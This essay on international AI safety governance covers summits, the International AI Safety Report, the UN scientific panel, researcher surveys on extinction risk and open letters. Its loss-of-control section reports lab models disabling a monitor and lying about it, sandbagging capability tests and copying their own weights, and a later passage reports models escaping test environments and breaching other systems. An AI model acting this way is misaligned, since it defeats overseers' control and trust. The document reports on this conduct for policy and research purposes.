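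The ranking reflects only the organisations that chose to write in, so it isn't a representative poll, and "safety" at the UN covers much more than catastrophic risk. But the ranking helps explain the New Delhi summit. Most UN members are developing countries, and a government with no experts to test AI systems may reasonably want those experts before it wants rules on testing. The ranking also suggests that summit texts written by governments will tend to give safety less weight than researchers or campaigners would.

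The Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The New York session and the Geneva summit both fall within that year. Neither can bind the United States, which sent a White House adviser to the July dialogue to speak mainly about adoption and growth.

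China promotes its own forum, the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which combines a trade show, an academic conference and a diplomatic meeting. President Xi Jinping opened the 2026 edition, held from 17 to 20 July, and Guterres attended. There, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, mainly to help developing countries catch up. A month earlier, the United States and 34 other countries had signed a statement in Washington supporting a pro-growth approach to AI, so both powers are now seeking signatories for their own texts.

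The host's closing text, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has 15 points, four of which are mostly about danger. It calls for AI that "always remains under human control", asks leading companies to develop frontier models prudently, and proposes emergency mechanisms against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. A chair's statement is easier to write than a declaration because the host can publish it without collecting signatures. It shows what China wanted on the record, but not how many of the other countries present agreed.

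On 9 November, France returned to AI safety, a subject that had nearly disappeared from its own summit. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to warn one another about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign, although both had accepted the Seoul commitments. The United States and China, the two most important states in AI, did not sign either.

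### What scientists do at a summit

Researchers at a government summit advise, argue and sometimes publicly endorse the results, but they don't negotiate the declaration. At Bletchley they joined round-table discussions with ministers, and Bengio was given a report to write. In Seoul, the UK government published comments from Bengio, Ya-Qin Zhang and Gillian Hadfield approving of the companies' commitments. All three have signed IDAIS statements. Bengio qualified his support by adding that regulation would "obviously" have to follow.

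Scientists also speak at side events. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises one in New Delhi on 20 February, where Russell and Jaan Tallinn appeared with ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the head of the OECD. Russell distinguished the technical problem of building safe systems from the political problem of ensuring that people build only safe ones. Tallinn wanted a slowdown in the race towards superintelligence. Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister, compared AI rules to the distances airports keep between aircraft, which authorities set only after long research and testing.

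By then the draft declaration was at least ten days old, so nobody on the panel could realistically have changed it. The speakers may have influenced the ministers beside them or the next summit, but outsiders would struggle to trace that influence.

A government deciding whether to endorse a summit text has to consider its allies, its industry and what the text might later oblige it to do, as well as what its scientists believe. Expert opinion may have little effect on the decision. The United States signed in Seoul in May 2024 but refused to sign in Paris nine months later, after electing a new president, even though American AI researchers had not changed their minds.

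The same caution applies to the stronger texts. The Bletchley declaration includes the word "catastrophic" because 28 governments could accept it, but the chair's summary records that attendees disagreed about which risks mattered most. Of those 28 governments, 26 later endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention catastrophic harm. The IDAIS scientists issued their London warning about cyberattacks only two months after New Delhi. China also endorsed the New Delhi text, and five months later it issued a statement in Shanghai calling for AI to remain under human control.

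## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

The governments at Bletchley Park promised very little, but they supported a scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The International AI Safety Report is now a yearly assessment, and it can cover disputed questions that negotiators would probably drop from a declaration. How freely its writers can do this depends on who can overrule them.

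In July 2026 a panel of 40 experts published a second assessment, for the United Nations. Bengio co-chairs that panel too.

### A yearly report on a summit timetable

Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, inspired the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version came out in May 2024, for the Seoul summit. The first full report followed in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit. The team also published two shorter updates in late 2025. Most of the secretariat's staff work for the UK's AI Security Institute, and the rest for Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

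Summit dates give the writers a fixed deadline, which is awkward in a fast-moving field. They finished the 2025 edition on 5 December 2024, but before it came out, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had beaten every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a chair's note added to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) admitted that he and many other experts had until recently thought one of these results out of reach, and told readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the team stopped writing.

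The next edition was also soon out of date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) used evidence published before December 2025 and reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Who writes, who comments and who decides

The 2026 edition went through five stages:

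1. Bengio and two advisers planned it between February and July 2025.
2. More than 30 writers drafted the text. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led them, and three others took charge of chapters.
3. Specialists from outside the team read early drafts.
4. Three groups commented on a combined draft: an Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers (mostly academics), and representatives of companies and civil society organisations.
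5. The writers and Bengio considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

Governments take part only in the fourth stage. They and several international organisations nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who give "technical feedback only" and cannot veto any of the text. The writers jointly control the content, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it, although the text does not necessarily represent his views, according to a disclaimer. That is reasonable for a summary of other people's research, but it means nobody vouches for every sentence. The published description of the process includes no rule for settling disagreements among the writers.

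Many of the nominees are officials. For the 2025 edition, at least 13 of 30 countries, including Britain and the United States, nominated someone from a government department or agency. Brazil and South Korea chose university researchers, and Japan chose someone from Sony.

AI developers can comment on the draft but don't write it. Reviewers from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, read the 2026 draft, and no writer lists an AI developer as an employer. Zhipu AI reviewed the 2025 edition, but no Chinese company appears among the 2026 reviewers. Civil society reviewers are less separate from the writing, since five organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Carnegie Endowment, appear both as reviewers and as employers of writers.

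The International AI Safety Report recommends no policy. Each section about a risk ends with the choices that policymakers face. The section on loss of control, for instance, says that keeping AI out of critical systems could deprive society of some of the technology's benefits, while allowing it in could raise the risk if safeguards fail. Because the report doesn't recommend policies, its evidence is harder to dismiss as an argument for a particular law.

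### Which governments took part

Thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the 2025 edition. The countries included China, India and the United States, which nominated Saif Khan of its Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists the same three organisations and 29 of the same countries, all but the United States.

The contributors' pages don't explain the absence, and they introduce the list of nominators with "including", so the list may be incomplete. But the absence fits the American position since early 2025. The first edition was completed while the previous president was still in office, and two months after its completion the new administration refused to sign the Paris statement.

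Both editions state that the text does not represent the views of the governments that supported it, so the lists don't show who agrees with the findings. China's nomination doesn't show that Beijing accepts the findings about catastrophic risk. Despite the missing American nomination, researchers at Harvard, Stanford, Princeton and other American universities helped to write the 2026 edition.

### What climate scientists gain from government approval

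Governments have much more power over the IPCC. Oweke, who formerly represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. They approve these summaries line by line, which Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". The scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence.

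Approval gives the IPCC's findings political weight, because a government that has accepted every line of a summary will find it hard to dismiss the science later. The tradeoff is that a government can hold up a sentence it dislikes, and the work is slow, with each assessment taking six to seven years. Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. If a similar body had started work when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its first assessment would be due in late 2028 or 2029.

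The International AI Safety Report can come out every year and include sentences that no government likes, but governments have not committed themselves to any of it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's electronics minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that "safety and security remain critical priorities". Later that month his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". If governments had had to approve the report's summary line by line, either the summary would have been milder or India would have found it more embarrassing to leave safety out of the declaration.

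The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed one compromise between the two methods, in which experts would draft a UN report and a separate advisory council would review it and add notes. Readers could then see any objections, and the disputed sentences would stay in the report.

### Loss of control in three editions

Loss of control is hard to assess because nobody can count past cases of it. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They argue that it could happen only if the systems had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity.

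Most of the evidence on ability comes from laboratories. When researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. One model copied to a new server what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and agents tended to lose track of long tasks.

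An experiment shows how a system could develop a harmful tendency that nobody intended. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that looked identical to the intended one during training.

The setting matters because an agent that can rent computers and run code can do damage in many more ways than a customer-service chatbot can. Companies under competitive pressure may grant that access before they have good safeguards.

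The risk depends on all three conditions being met, which helps explain why informed people disagree so much about it. If the conditions were independent, someone who gave each a 10% chance would put the overall risk at 0.1%, while someone who gave each a 70% chance would put it at 34%. In practice the conditions are linked, since people tend to give more capable systems more access, but moderate differences over each one can still produce a very large difference in the total.

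According to the International AI Safety Report, some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence too weak to tell how today's abilities and tendencies would develop. They give no probability of their own and don't say how many experts hold each view, so "some experts" could mean a twentieth of the field or half of it. IPCC authors, by contrast, use a fixed scale, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%.

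The International AI Safety Report's conclusion about whether existing systems could cause loss of control has not changed since 2024, but its findings have become less reassuring. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reported broad agreement that current systems posed "no significant loss of control risk". The January 2025 edition, which Tegmark and colleagues quote in the first Singapore Consensus, still described a "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the necessary capabilities. The 2026 edition reported "early signs of relevant capabilities", though not at a level that would allow loss of control.

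The 2026 section also states the limit directly and supports it with test results, rather than appealing to expert agreement as before. This is an improvement, because readers can check a test result more easily than a claim about what most experts think. It also makes the conclusion easier to overturn, since it depends on what agents could do in 2025.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found such scenarios only weakly plausible, but recommended continuing to monitor the abilities that could make them possible.

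### The UN's panel of 40

The United Nations has moved more slowly and included many more countries. Fudan University traces the UN's scientific panel to an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023. The body recommended a panel in September 2024, and member states accepted the idea that month. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025.

Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding it and more say in nominating its members, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies. The final resolution was vague about procedure, so the panel has to write most of its own rules.

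Guterres drew up a shortlist, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the journalist who had spoken at the 2025 IASEAI conference, as co-chairs.

*Panel Members*, the membership list of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, names people from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa, whereas only three of the 29 countries whose governments are listed as being behind the 2026 AI Safety Report are African. China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Four members work mainly for American technology companies: Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Such companies only review the Safety Report, but their employees on the panel help decide what the panel's text says.

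| | IPCC summaries | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Appoint the members |
| Who controls the wording | Governments approve each line | The writers and the chair | The members |
| Time between reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |

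### The July 2026 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, just under four months after its first meeting. By then, its members had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They describe a "broad consensus" in the report and explain that no member has to endorse every point.

They cover much more than catastrophic risk. They report, for example, that AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes can cause, and that the screening worked because clinics were ready to treat the patients it identified. They describe a translation program that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language with at least seven million speakers. They omit autonomous weapons because the General Assembly excluded military uses from the panel's mandate.

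The panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It is more cautious about biological weapons. Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous organisms, but the panel considers the extent of the danger poorly understood.

The panel describes its work as relevant to policy without prescribing any, but it doesn't always keep to this. It calls for more sustained talks between developers, governments and scientists, and describes a UN platform as "one promising option" for hosting them. That suggestion may be right, but it is about policy, and it favours the UN, which created the panel. Guterres, who was not bound by the panel's limit, told governments at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

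Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that the panel identified the concentration of computing power, data and talent in a few companies but recommended no reforms to redistribute control. This is a fair complaint about the limits of such reports, but the General Assembly had told the panel not to prescribe policy.

### How independent the panel is

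Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, published their criticism a week after the launch. They argue that readers cannot tell how the panel would resist pressure from governments or companies, though they don't accuse it of having given in to any.

Money is the clearest example. The panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not say how much they gave or on what conditions. It also published no declarations of its members' financial interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a public database, and the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a committee to review them. This criticism is hard to answer, particularly because four members work for companies whose products the panel assesses.

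Tucker and colleagues go too far in claiming that the panel's documents address neither kind of independence. In the July report, the members say that each has promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. The UN staff who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. These safeguards cover orders but not subtler influences, such as a salary or the hope of another grant.

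The most serious objection is that the disclaimer doesn't identify the points on which the panel's members disagreed or explain how they resolved them. The General Assembly asked the panel to record where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, and forty experts from different disciplines must have disagreed about something. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, present rival views with the evidence for each, and say how confident it is.

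Two of their other criticisms are weaker. They complain that the panel warns against relying on AI companies' tests of their own models while using evidence from companies and groups close to them. But the panel's benchmark scores come partly from Epoch AI, a research group that doesn't build the models. They also say that the panel puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of existing harms, reflecting the interests of its most prominent members. But none of the eight headings under its main findings mentions catastrophe, and several are about inequality, languages and human rights. They are right that the panel should explain how it chose its priorities.

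Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so this criticism comes from someone who wanted it to exist. Oweke, who also hopes it will succeed, similarly concludes that the panel needs open procedures and rigorous rules for selecting evidence before its first full report.

### Two assessments with the same chair

Before the UN panel existed, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued for two assessments. It said a separate group should keep producing a narrow annual report on advanced AI, because a UN process would be slower and less technical. Putting both under one organisation could compromise the narrower report's speed, focus and independence.

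The 2026 Safety Report followed this division of labour. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, and concentrated on risks from the most capable systems. It left AI's wider effects on society to the UN panel. The panel has dealt with those effects, but it also covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and loss of control, so the panel and the report overlap on the most severe risks.

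The Safety Report and the UN panel share people as well as sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent bodies would be. At least five of the 40 UN panel members, including Bengio, have worked on the Safety Report as chair, writers or advisers. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the 2025 Safety Report's advisory panel. The UN panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report repeatedly, and cites no other source when it warns that the public largely depends on AI developers' goodwill for assurance of safety.

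The UN panel also adopted the Safety Report's idea of an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues warn that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The UN panel's executive summary mentions only the danger that evidence will arrive too late. A minister who reads just that summary will get a stronger case for acting now than the original argument supports.

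The same happens with loss of control. The Safety Report's executive summary states that current systems lack the abilities to pose this risk. The UN panel's summary doesn't include this, and emphasises that AI agents already violate some instructions and that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. Both accounts can be true. But later in its report, the panel supports its point about the lack of reliable methods by citing a theoretical paper from 2015, which can't show what researchers can do in 2026.

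The UN panel can offer a useful second opinion only if members who haven't worked on the Safety Report examine the same studies and explain where they reach different conclusions. They could do this in the panel's first full report, which is due in time for the UN's second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

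## Expert opinion without a meeting: surveys and open letters

The International AI Safety Report notes that some experts find human extinction from AI plausible, but it doesn't say how many. A survey can supply a number, and it can also reach people whom organisers of a safety meeting wouldn't think to invite, such as a researcher who has published a single paper on image compression.

Katja Grace, who wrote the 2015 study of Asilomar, runs the best-known surveys of this kind at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. She invites people who have recently published at leading venues, regardless of their views on risk. The first two rounds, in 2016 and 2022, covered authors at NeurIPS and ICML. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the median respondent in 2016 gave a 5% chance to an outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)".

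### The 2023 survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third round, held in October 2023. The researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, three other large conferences or one journal. They had working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and 2,778 (15%) answered. After a trial showed that more people took part if offered $50, the researchers offered it to everyone. They kept the invitation vague so that people's views about danger would not affect whether they took part.

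Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For one, they had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The other was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random.

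| What respondents estimated | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean | Answers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run outcome is extremely bad | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

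### How a median of 5% fits a mean of 16%

The mean in the second row is about three times the median, although both are calculated from the same 1,321 answers. To see how this can happen, suppose eleven researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 20, 40 and 80%. The median is the sixth answer, 5%. The answers add up to 178, so the mean is 178/11, or about 16.2%.

The two most worried people contribute 120 of those 178 points. If the person who answered 80% had answered 20% instead, the mean would have dropped to 10.7% and the median would still have been 5%. A very low answer can't offset a very high one, because an answer can be 95 points above the median but only five points below it.

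The median better shows what a typical respondent thinks. The mean makes more sense as a single estimate of the risk if every respondent is equally likely to be right. Neither figure shows how much respondents disagree. In the example, four of the eleven put the risk at 2% or less, while one thinks the disaster is likely. The real answers were just as scattered, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

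### How far wording moved the answers

Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the people who were asked specifically about loss of control gave higher estimates, with a median of 10% instead of 5%. Different people answered the two versions, but the 3.2-point gap between the means is unlikely to be due to chance with samples of this size, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. Describing a particular route to disaster probably makes it easier to imagine.

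Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When a similar question asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wrote that experts agreed the systems that worried the group were likely in the coming decades. If the scientists meant machines that can do everything people can, the 2047 forecast roughly supports their claim, but the 2116 forecast doesn't.

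Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Those who were first shown the odds of some rare events gave much lower estimates. The effect may be smaller among AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but a 5% median is still best read as a small chance worth taking seriously rather than as a measurement.

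### The 85% who didn't answer

In a survey by AI Impacts, about 1,560 people gave extremely bad outcomes from AI at least a 5% chance. They were 58% of those who answered the question, but only about 8% of the people AI Impacts reached by email. The survey doesn't establish whether most of the field shares their view, because the people who didn't reply may think differently from those who did.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to believe that the survey's respondents represent the wider field. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people gave up in annoyance at questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said that the effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. The best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also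 5%, and they had no obvious reason to take the survey to spread alarm.

This is a convincing defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean. If a tenth of the respondents were safety enthusiasts who answered 50% on average, they would contribute five points to the mean while barely moving the median. Some people who attend safety meetings did take part, including Yoshua Bengio, Bart Selman, Dan Hendrycks and Stephen Casper, who all agreed to be named.

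Known differences in response rates could bias the results in different directions. Women were less likely than men to answer and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, but they gave higher estimates of the risk.

### What the wider field wanted in 2023

On research, the respondents largely agreed with people who attend safety meetings. Seventy per cent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 48% in 2016. A small majority also thought the alignment problem was very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

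Respondents disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When asked what pace would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. More of them worried about the spread of false information, which 86% said deserved substantial or extreme concern, than about catastrophe. For dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%.

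### Newer surveys

AAAI, which had run the 2009 panel, organised another in 2024. Its president, Francesca Rossi, and a group of 24 experienced researchers covered 17 topics and surveyed the wider community, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The survey received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research.

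Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* says the report's scepticism about current routes to AGI came from "a panel of hundreds". The hundreds were survey respondents, and the panel was about the size of the 2009 panel. Doubting those routes also doesn't mean researchers think AI is safe, since a criminal can do a lot of damage with a system well short of AGI.

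*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much more alarming answers from 272 experts, collected in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts gave each of 18 risks, out of 24, a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual.

A catastrophe in this study could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A single severe hurricane can cost that much, so the result isn't comparable to a 5% chance of extinction. Still, if the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. They aren't independent, since one cyberattack could count as several of these risks, and the experts may also have judged each risk without considering what their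 answers implied together.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In a 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress. Opinion has probably moved towards slowing down, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between their results is a poor measure of how far.

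### How expert forecasts have fared

People can already check experts' forecasts of AI capabilities, unlike their forecasts of extinction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of capability forecasts. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting political events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18.

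The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

Todd did not do much better. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

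The timing of Todd's article exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because by October 2026 a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too slow, but it was too early to call most of them too fast. Not every group was far off. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters expected AI to score 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but it scored 82%.

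These errors are a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the 2023 and 2024 surveys suggest. They also weaken one argument for delay, which is that experts expect there to be decades to prepare. They don't show that the 5% estimate for extinction is too low, because someone can be wrong about how soon a technology arrives and right about how dangerous it is.

### One sentence about extinction

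An open letter lets people agree in public without meeting. The organisers of the 2015 letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference avoided mentioning extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement solely about extinction. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

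Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories on the day the statement was released. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among them. The organisers' online announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, adds that executives from Microsoft and Google signed, "but notably not Meta".

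The signatories did not say how likely extinction was, who should prevent it or how. A researcher who gave the median answer in the AI Impacts survey could sign without contradiction, and so could someone who put the risk at 1%, since people insure against smaller dangers. The statement is therefore good evidence that serious people are concerned about the risk, but it reveals almost nothing about what they think governments should do.

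The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains its limited aims, which were to make the subject easier to raise and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. The 2017 Asilomar conference had already done this for its attendees, and the statement reached a wider audience by publishing its signatories' names.

### Two letters from 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, has 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies. They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development.

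The letter asks for the ability to pause AI development but doesn't call for a pause, so someone who wants one next year and someone who hopes never to need one can both sign. The published comments show this range. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow "a deadly race". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said that such a scheme would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

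The letter is most impressive for its signatories. Besides Sutskever, they include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The IDAIS dialogues mostly lacked employees of Western AI developers. The signatories also have an interest in the outcome, since the companies already ahead could be protected if governments imposed a pace on everyone.

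Individuals sometimes make stronger claims than hundreds of people would agree to sign. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano of Anthropic saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that leading AI researchers backed the warning.

The letter of 13 October 2026 is narrower and more practical. That summer, AI models had escaped from their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents and eventually publish it. Until governments created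 the body, developers would have to initially isolate new models from outside networks and accept independent oversight.

Hinton and Bengio also signed a later open letter, which called for an international AI regulator. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) quotes another signatory, David Lie of the University of Toronto, as saying the group drafted the letter after talking to people in both AI and computer security. Nearly 70 of the signatories, about one in six, were Canadian. Far fewer than a sixth of the world's AI researchers are in Canada, so the list probably reflects whom the drafters knew.

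### Who is missing from each kind of evidence

*Pacing the Frontier* grew from 1,171 signatures in an earlier version to 1,386. Nobody counted the employees who read it and declined to sign, or asked them why. They may have thought the danger exaggerated, wanted a stronger text, or worried about their jobs. The 400 signatures on the October letter could equally reflect overwhelming support among scientists or support from a small minority, because most scientists were probably never asked.

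A survey has the advantage that its organisers know how many people they asked and can compare those who answered with those who didn't, as AI Impacts did for gender and education. Surveys are also anonymous, so sceptics lose nothing by answering, whereas they can't register their view by signing an open letter they disagree with. A low response rate still leaves plenty of room for error. AI Impacts points out that a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a response rate of 4%, against its own 15%. AI Impacts is defending its own work here, but the difference is a good reason not to judge a survey by its size.

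An audience that selects itself can be as unrepresentative as one chosen by invitation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was 40–60%, about ten times that of the AI researchers. Some of the gap came from changes to the question and from two years of rapid progress in AI, but much of it probably came from who chose to attend.

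Letters are better than surveys at showing what particular people will stand behind, because the signatories are named. Amodei and Pachocki can expect journalists to remind them of what they signed, but nobody can be held to an anonymous survey figure of 5%.

### Researchers who reject the focus on catastrophe

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter. He has argued that the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) places him at one end of expert opinion, with a P(doom) of effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who signed the Asilomar principles, at the other, with 99%.

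LeCun may well be right about the incidents, but this is a weaker objection to the letter than it seems. Poor engineering can cause very serious accidents, and containment standards are an engineering remedy, so a person who expects no existential catastrophe could still support every measure in the letter. LeCun's argument is stronger against the 2023 statement, whose signatories had to accept that the risk of extinction deserved attention.

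Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defend a different kind of scepticism in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They compare AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change society because organisations had to learn how to use them. They therefore think people will have time to adapt, and that making institutions more resilient is more useful than preparing for a sudden takeover. They still expect AI to be important, and by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable.

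The forecasting record supports part of their case. AI's abilities grew much faster than most experts expected, while its effects on employment and economic output remained small. The best reply is that some disasters don't depend on slow-moving organisations. A criminal can use AI to attack a power grid without an organisation's approval, and the models that broke into other companies' systems did so during testing, before customers had adopted them.

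Other researchers object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The 2023 survey suggests that most of the field doesn't see a choice between the two. AI Impacts gave some respondents a definition of safety research that included work on bias, and others a definition that left it out. Support for more safety research was nearly the same in both groups.

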